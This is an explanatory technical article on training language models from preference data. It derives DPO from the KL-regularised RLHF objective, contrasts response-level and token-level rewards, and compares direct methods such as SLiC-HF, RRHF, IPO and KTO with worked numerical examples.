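# Training language models on preferences without a reward model: response-level and token-level methods compared

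## What does a reward model do, and what does it mean to train without one?

Preference training comes after a language model has learned to predict text. People or other AI systems compare answers to the same request, and the training makes the model produce the preferred kind of answer more often. The classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. It first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the judges will prefer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the reward model can be left out. Its method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

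Preference training is now one of several training stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics. He says preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify, and improves capability to a lesser extent.

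### Policies, reference models and preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the step yields a response $y$. In reinforcement learning, a rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions is a policy, and a language model fits that description in two ways. The action can be the next token, with the prompt and the text so far as the situation. Or the action can be the whole response, with the prompt alone as the situation. Both descriptions lead to the same numbers, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

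$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a response splits exactly into one term per token. Much of the argument over "response-level" and "token-level" methods depends on this identity.

Preference training starts from a policy that can already answer questions. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ should stay close to a frozen copy of this starting policy, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The label applies to the whole response, so if a chosen answer contains nine good sentences and one false one, the pair doesn't show which sentence is false.

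### The classical pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts.
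2. **Reward modelling.** The contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, over 33,000 prompts. Four ranked responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. A reward model learned to predict the winner of each pair.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy wrote responses to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores.

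The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought a clear gain and PPO added to it, so the improvement came from the whole pipeline.

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the common design, in which the network takes the prompt $x$ and the full response $y$ together and computes the score $r(x,y)$ from its internal representation at the last position, after processing both.

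The judges supply choices, though, and the reward model has to supply scores. The Bradley-Terry model bridges the gap with an assumption about how scores produce choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted chance that a judge picks the higher-scored response is about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own example answers scored 0 on average.

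Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ so that the observed choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the preference pairs. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the judge chose the response scored 2, and about 1.31 if the judge chose the other. The push on the gap between the scores is also nearly three times as strong when the ranking is wrong (0.73 against 0.27), so training concentrates on the pairs that the reward model misorders.

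Reward model scores predict people's preferences only roughly. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors inside it. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so much of the error probably reflects real disagreement among people. Bradley-Terry also cannot represent some patterns of preference. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of one number to each response can reproduce those preferences. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques*, say that scoring responses one at a time cannot handle inconsistent labels, and they describe methods that model the preference between two responses without such scores.

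### Reward with a leash

A policy that chased the score alone would find the reward model's mistakes. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$, a response that the policy has made 20 times as likely as under the reference model loses $0.05 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.15$ units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since an unpenalised policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

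The penalty matters more in some set-ups than in others. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$, but its runs with larger reward models did better with 0.0325. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that Anthropic used a weight of only 0.001 and found no significant effect on training. These values are not directly comparable, because a reward model with a wider spread of scores needs a larger $\beta$ for the same restraint.

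KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The sum weights each response by its probability under $P$, so the order of the two distributions matters. The objective above uses reverse KL, which puts the policy first. It averages over the policy's responses and is large when the policy gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. Forward KL puts the reference model first. It averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy almost never gives responses that the reference model gives often.

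Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and the policy drifts until it gives one of them 99% of the time. Reverse KL is then about 0.64 and forward KL about 1.61. If the policy drops the other answer completely, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL becomes infinite. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a policy only modestly for narrowing its range of answers, a tendency known as mode-seeking. Forward KL is mass-covering, meaning that it stays finite only if the policy keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might produce. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) connect the mode-seeking side of reverse KL with a loss of diversity in the trained model's answers in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*.

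### One score, but an update at every token

The objective treats a response as a unit, and Ouyang and colleagues accordingly describe their set-up as a bandit problem, the name in reinforcement learning for a task with a single action and a single payoff. PPO, however, works on sequences of actions and expects a reward after each one. Implementations reconcile the two by giving each token its own share of the KL penalty and adding the reward model's score only at the last token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, write the reward at position $t$ as

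$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t < T \\[3mm] r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t = T \end{cases}$$

An invented response of four tokens, with a score of 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, shows the bookkeeping:

| Token | Policy's probability divided by reference model's | KL term | Reward model's score | Reward for the token |
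|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.035 | none | −0.035 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.035 | none | +0.035 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.069 | 1 | 0.931 |

Token 3 gets a small bonus because the policy has made it less likely than before. The penalty is positive on average, but it can be negative for a single token. Splitting the penalty across tokens doesn't change the total reward. The four token rewards add up to 0.931, and applying the penalty once to the whole response also gives $1 - 0.05 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.931$, because the response's probability has risen by a factor of $2 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4$.

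This division of labour is still in use. *Secrets of RLHF* traces the per-token penalty to Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work on summarisation, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the usual practice. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same scheme and notes that one can view RLHF at the level of tokens or completions.

A score at the end still has to influence the tokens before it. PPO does this with yet another network, the value model, which estimates from a partial response how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the reward it brings plus the change in that estimate:

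$$A_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when a certain token appears, that token has an advantage of about 0.3, before the reward model has scored anything. PPO then makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely. It also limits each step by clipping the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The old probability comes from a recent snapshot of the policy, which *Back to Basics* (2024) distinguishes from the reference model.

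Zhong and colleagues argue that the dense penalty is mismatched with the learned reward, which is sparse and so makes learning harder. Xiao and Zhu reply, in effect, that the reward is less sparse than it appears, because each token receives an estimate of all the reward still to come during training. They add that the quality of a text often shows only once it is complete. Both points can be true, since every token does receive a signal, but that signal is only as good as the value model's guess about which tokens contributed to the final score.

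### Training without a separate scorer

DPO removes the reward model and the value model and keeps the policy and the reference model. It does not remove the idea of a reward. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same KL-regularised objective and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, and show that the policy itself can take over the job of the scorer, through the quantity

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

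This implicit reward is high when training has made a response much more likely than it was under the reference model. A method is therefore called "reward-model-free" if it doesn't train a separate scorer, even if its mathematics assumes a reward throughout. The label covers a range of methods. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists DPO as having an implicit reward model but leaves the reward columns blank for five other methods, four of which also don't use a reference model.

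Training without a reward model also tends to change where the responses come from, although the two choices are separate. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while in online training the current policy writes new ones for people or a model to judge. PPO is online in this sense because the reward model can score new responses at any time without new human labels. DPO in its original form is offline because it learns from a stored set of pairs. A direct method can also be online if people or a model compare new pairs as the policy changes, and the survey lists examples that use AI judges. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Wang and colleagues class InstructGPT as offline because its human comparisons come from a collected dataset, even though the policy writes new responses throughout PPO.

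A further choice is easy to confuse with the presence or absence of a reward model: whether the method models preference for the response as a whole or for each token. Because DPO is both the best-known direct method and a response-level one, the two properties can look like one. They vary independently:

| | Preference modelled per response | Preference modelled per token |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate reward model** | Classical RLHF, as in InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning with token rewards, as in Reinforced Token Optimization (Zhong and colleagues) |
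| **No separate reward model** | DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) | TDPO (Zeng and colleagues) |

Classical RLHF belongs in the left-hand column, even though it updates the model token by token, because its reward model gives a single score to the finished response. Reinforced Token Optimization gives PPO a learned reward at every token. Those rewards come from a model already trained with DPO, a direct method, so the distinction between the rows is less sharp in this case than it appears in the table. TDPO (Token-level Direct Preference Optimization) rewrites the preference model as a sum over tokens and adds a forward-KL term at each position.

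All four examples learn from the same kind of label, a comparison of two complete responses. A token-level method has to infer any value it assigns to a single token from those comparisons and from the probabilities of the models involved.

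## How can preference pairs train a language model directly?

DPO starts from the objective of classical RLHF and solves it in closed form. The solution gives the best policy for any reward, and it can be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is best. Lambert's *Lecture 6* derives the loss in four steps, each a few lines of algebra: find the best policy, rearrange the formula to give the reward, substitute that reward into the Bradley-Terry model, and read off the loss.

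### From a reward to the best policy

For one prompt, the objective is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. Both parts are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit inside a single average, with the reward moved into a logarithm:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log g(x,y)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

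Here $g(x,y)$ is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If these reweighted values summed to 1 over all responses, the average would be a KL divergence. They generally don't, so the next step divides them by their sum, the normalising constant $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

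The objective then equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer with probability 0.8 and a better one with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, the plain answer keeps its weight of 0.8 and the better one gets $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$. The sum is 2.28, so the best policy gives the better answer about 65% of the time. With β = 1, it does so about 23% of the time, because the stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the policy close to it.

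Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work. It is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

### From the policy back to a reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

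The first two terms together are the implicit reward. In the example, it is −0.08 for the plain answer and 0.12 for the better one. Adding $\beta \log Z(x) \approx 0.08$ to each restores the original rewards of 0 and 0.2.

The constant is still unknown, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

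$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta \Big[\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

If a dataset compared answers to two different prompts, the difference between two constants would remain, and the method would have to estimate it.

Losing the constant does no harm, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. Among rewards that differ only by such an amount, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry can. The constant also cancels for rankings of more than two responses.

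### The loss and its gradient

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ stand for the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$h_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad h_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

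This is the loss used to train the reward model in the classical pipeline, with the implicit reward in place of the learned score. Computing it requires four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each model. Training doesn't require generating any text.

In one example pair, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, so the policy makes it $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the reference model does. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as likely under the policy as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin between them is 0.5. The predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$.

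The gradient shows what training does with such a pair. If $u$ is the margin, the derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen and drops out, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

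A training step moves against the gradient. The second bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor in front of it sets how hard the pair pushes. That weight is the probability which the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice:

| Situation (β = 0.1) | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss | Weight |
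|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The pair above | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| The same pair with the label reversed | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Clearly ranked correctly | +20 | −20 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Clearly ranked wrongly | −20 | +20 | −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Without the fading weight, the loss could keep pushing rejected responses down at full strength indefinitely, because a log-probability has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On a summarisation task, it produced text that repeated the word "when" over and over.

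The loss contains no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, through the reference model. For example, suppose judges choose one answer over another 62% of the time. At a margin of 0.5, the majority's labels raise the margin with weight 0.38 and the minority's lower it with weight 0.62. These effects cancel because $0.62 \times 0.38 = 0.38 \times 0.62$. A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of 5 between the log-ratios when β = 0.1, but a gap of only 1 when β = 0.5, so the policy stops closer to the reference model with the larger β.

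### What the equivalence assumes

Each step of the DPO derivation depends on a condition. Substituting the reward expression into the preference probability is valid only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The classical reward model has the same limitation, and some later direct losses relax this assumption.

The formula for the best policy assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network cannot represent the best policy, DPO finds the closest fit to the true preferences among the rewards that the policy can express. Which fit is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

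Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Training starts from equal probabilities, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Judges usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to about $1/\beta$. With β = 10, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.97. More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A separate reward model could learn all three rewards, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how large the effect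 is in a language model with billions of parameters.

Limited model capacity can also put classical training at a disadvantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares classical training with DPO under unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy, both methods reach the same optimum. If only the policy is too limited, classical training does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as classical training. If both are too limited, either method can do better. In small tests with GPT-2-large, classical training beat an online form of DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, but did worse when the reward model was weakened.

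The third condition is that the pairs cover the responses that matter. In Rafailov and colleagues' method, the reference model generates the responses that people compare. When a public dataset came from another model that was unavailable, they first fine-tuned their reference model on the chosen responses to narrow the mismatch. Training also changes the probability of kinds of answers that appear in no pair, but no comparison guides those changes. According to Gopalan and colleagues, two teams argued in 2024 that DPO can fail without strong coverage (Song and colleagues; Xu and colleagues). Coverage alone isn't sufficient, because the three-response example starts from a reference model that gives every response the same probability.

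Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. It need not, because the reference model's starting preference carries over:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

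In the worked pair, training has moved the gap between the two log-probabilities by 5 in favour of the chosen response. If the gap was −8 under the reference model, it is now −3, and the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. The loss is 0.47 regardless of the starting gap. Starting gaps of this size can easily arise when one response is longer, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below 1.

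This limits what a low DPO loss guarantees, but the derivation still holds, because the substitution into Bradley-Terry is an algebraic identity whichever response the best policy favours. Yang and colleagues note that classical RLHF would also produce a policy that prefers the rejected response, so the problem is better understood as a property of the KL-regularised objective that both methods share. A smaller β or a better reference model reduces the problem.

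### Same optimum, different results

Even when all the conditions hold, the two methods are guaranteed to reach the same result only with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real datasets contain a limited number of pairs, often with one label each. If two responses have been compared only once, the best fit to that label is a preference probability of 1, which requires an infinite margin. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards overfit and grow towards infinity. A reward model can overfit in the same way, but classical training uses its scores in a second stage, where a separate KL penalty limits their effect on the policy.

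The two methods also generalize differently beyond the training pairs. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so its probabilities must already reflect how good the likely continuations are. Shi and colleagues argue that this can make the policy's target much more complicated than the reward itself. They construct a two-token task where the reward of the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the error of a reward learner restricted to $k$ features shrinks like $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, $k \log d$ is about 69, while $d$ is 1,000.

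That comparison ignores constant factors and depends on a reward learner designed to exploit sparsity. For a version that is practical to compute, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where their lower limit for DPO applies. In their experiments with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, a reward model built on GPT-2-large still learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data became scarcer.

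### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, so a weak reward model, the explanation Shi and colleagues give, can't fully account for DPO's lead over PPO here.

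In a test of Reddit post summaries using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. The dialogue test was less conclusive because the team couldn't get an existing PPO-trained model to outperform the base version of Pythia-2.8B, where their own DPO training had started. They instead used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO performed about as well.

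Practitioners took some months to adopt DPO. Lambert recalls in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that they first had to find suitable data and settings, especially surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first of many popular models trained with DPO or a variant. Later ones include Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

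## Which methods avoid a reward model, and how do they differ?

DPO learns from pairs of responses, uses a loss that depends on the difference between their scores, needs a reference model, and starts after supervised fine-tuning. Other direct methods keep some of these design choices and change the rest. SLiC-HF and RRHF appeared in the spring of 2023, shortly before DPO, and IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO came after it.

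The methods differ in the form of the feedback, whether they use a reference model, and whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss depends on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, while a pointwise loss treats each response separately. Raising both scores by the same amount therefore changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one.

| Method | Feedback | Reference model | Preference loss | Separate supervised fine-tuning |
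|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Pairs | No | Pairwise | Yes |
| RRHF | Rankings of two or more responses | No | Pairwise, over all pairs in the ranking | Optional; the loss also imitates the best response |
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Pairwise | Yes |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Pairwise | Yes |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Pointwise | Usually |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Pairwise | No; the loss also imitates the chosen response |
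| SimPO | Pairs | No | Pairwise | Yes |

### Ranking losses before DPO

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a summarisation model with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The first part of the loss is zero once the log-probability of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin δ. The team set δ to 1, so a pair stops contributing to this part when the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. Until then, the gradient with respect to the log-probability gap is constant, whereas DPO's shrinks gradually as the gap grows. The second part trains the policy to keep imitating a target answer, which comes either from the fine-tuning data or from the best of the policy's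 own samples. This replaces a KL penalty and doesn't require a frozen copy of the model.

SLiC-HF has two versions, and only SLiC-HF-direct is a direct method, because it trains on the human comparisons as they are. In the other version, the fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each text, and a ranking model trained on human comparisons sorts them into pairs. The tests used Reddit posts and a 770-million-parameter summariser. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model ranked the fine-tuned model's summaries above human-written ones 45% of the time, SLiC-HF-direct's 83% and the other version's 86%. Further fine-tuning on only the summaries that people chose reached 52%, so the contrast with rejected summaries made a large difference.

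The ranked version's three-point lead is weak evidence, because the ranking model that judged the test had also picked that version's training pairs. SLiC-HF-direct's summaries kept growing longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues also used the ranking model to choose which of its checkpoints to keep. The summaries from that checkpoint averaged 41 words, against 27 for the human-written ones. In a test with human judges, the ranked version beat a 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons, but that test didn't include SLiC-HF-direct.

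RRHF, short for Rank Responses to align Human Feedback, learns from several responses at once. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each response by its average log-probability per token, $p_i$, and penalise every pair that is in the wrong order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x), \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

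Here $r_i$ is the quality score used to rank the responses and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. Averaging the log-probability over tokens keeps long responses from getting lower values merely because they have more tokens. If a worse response has an average of −1.2 and a better one −1.5, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. The pair adds nothing once the better response has the higher average. The last term trains the model to imitate the best response.

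RRHF can avoid a reward model by using rankings from people, but its main experiments took the rankings from a reward model and so removed only PPO's value and reference models. Starting from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, RRHF and PPO both reached an average reward of −1.03 on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. RRHF reached −0.96 with a second way of sampling the training responses. Picking the best of four answers from Alpaca before this training gave −0.97, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF teaches a model to produce the best of its sampled answers directly. If so, the quality of those samples limits what it can learn. Human judges preferred RRHF in 27% of comparisons and PPO in 25%, with ties in the rest.

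### IPO: a finite target

DPO's target margin is infinite when the labels for a pair all agree. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, sets a finite target instead. The argument for IPO, as summarised in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), is that near-unanimous preferences make DPO overfit the data and ignore the KL term.

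The reason is visible in a more general objective, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy's response $y$ competes with a response $y'$ from a fixed distribution $\mu$, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function of the probability that $y$ wins. Classical RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, so no finite penalty can balance it. IPO uses $\Psi(p) = p$, which never exceeds 1. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ again standing for the log-ratios of the two responses, its loss is

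$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The target of $1/(2\beta)$ follows from the objective. Suppose $\mu$ gives each response in a pair half the probability, and judges always prefer the chosen one. The chosen response wins every comparison with the rejected one and half of those with itself, an average of 0.75. The rejected response averages 0.25. In the best policy, the gap between the log-ratios equals the difference between these averages divided by β, which is $0.5/\beta$. When judges disagree, the opposing labels pull the gap below that value:

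| Judges who prefer the first response | Gap under IPO (β = 0.1) | Gap under DPO (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 99% | 4.9 | 46.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | infinite |

The same β restrains IPO more strongly throughout, so the sizes of the values in the two columns are not comparable. The qualitative difference is in the last step, from 99% to 100%, which barely changes IPO's target.

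Like DPO, IPO carries over the reference model's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours that response.

### KTO: single responses marked good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses, each with a label such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it needs no comparisons between responses. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) explains that, under this theory, people value an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as their current wealth.

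In KTO, the outcome is a response's log-ratio $h(x,y)$, and the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_y\, \sigma\big(\beta(h(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_y\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

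KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses, so a good response gains value only if its log-ratio rises above that average. The weights $\lambda_y$ can differ for good and bad labels, which helps when one kind is rare. *MR-Align* (2025) describes this separate treatment as robust to unbalanced labels.

KTO gives little weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas DPO gives them a lot. KTO's weight is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is the input to the logistic function. This expression peaks at 0.25 when $u = 0$ and shrinks on both sides. At $u = -4$ it is about 0.02, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98. KTO's low weighting of these examples protects the policy from labelling errors, but the policy also learns little from difficult examples that are correctly labelled.

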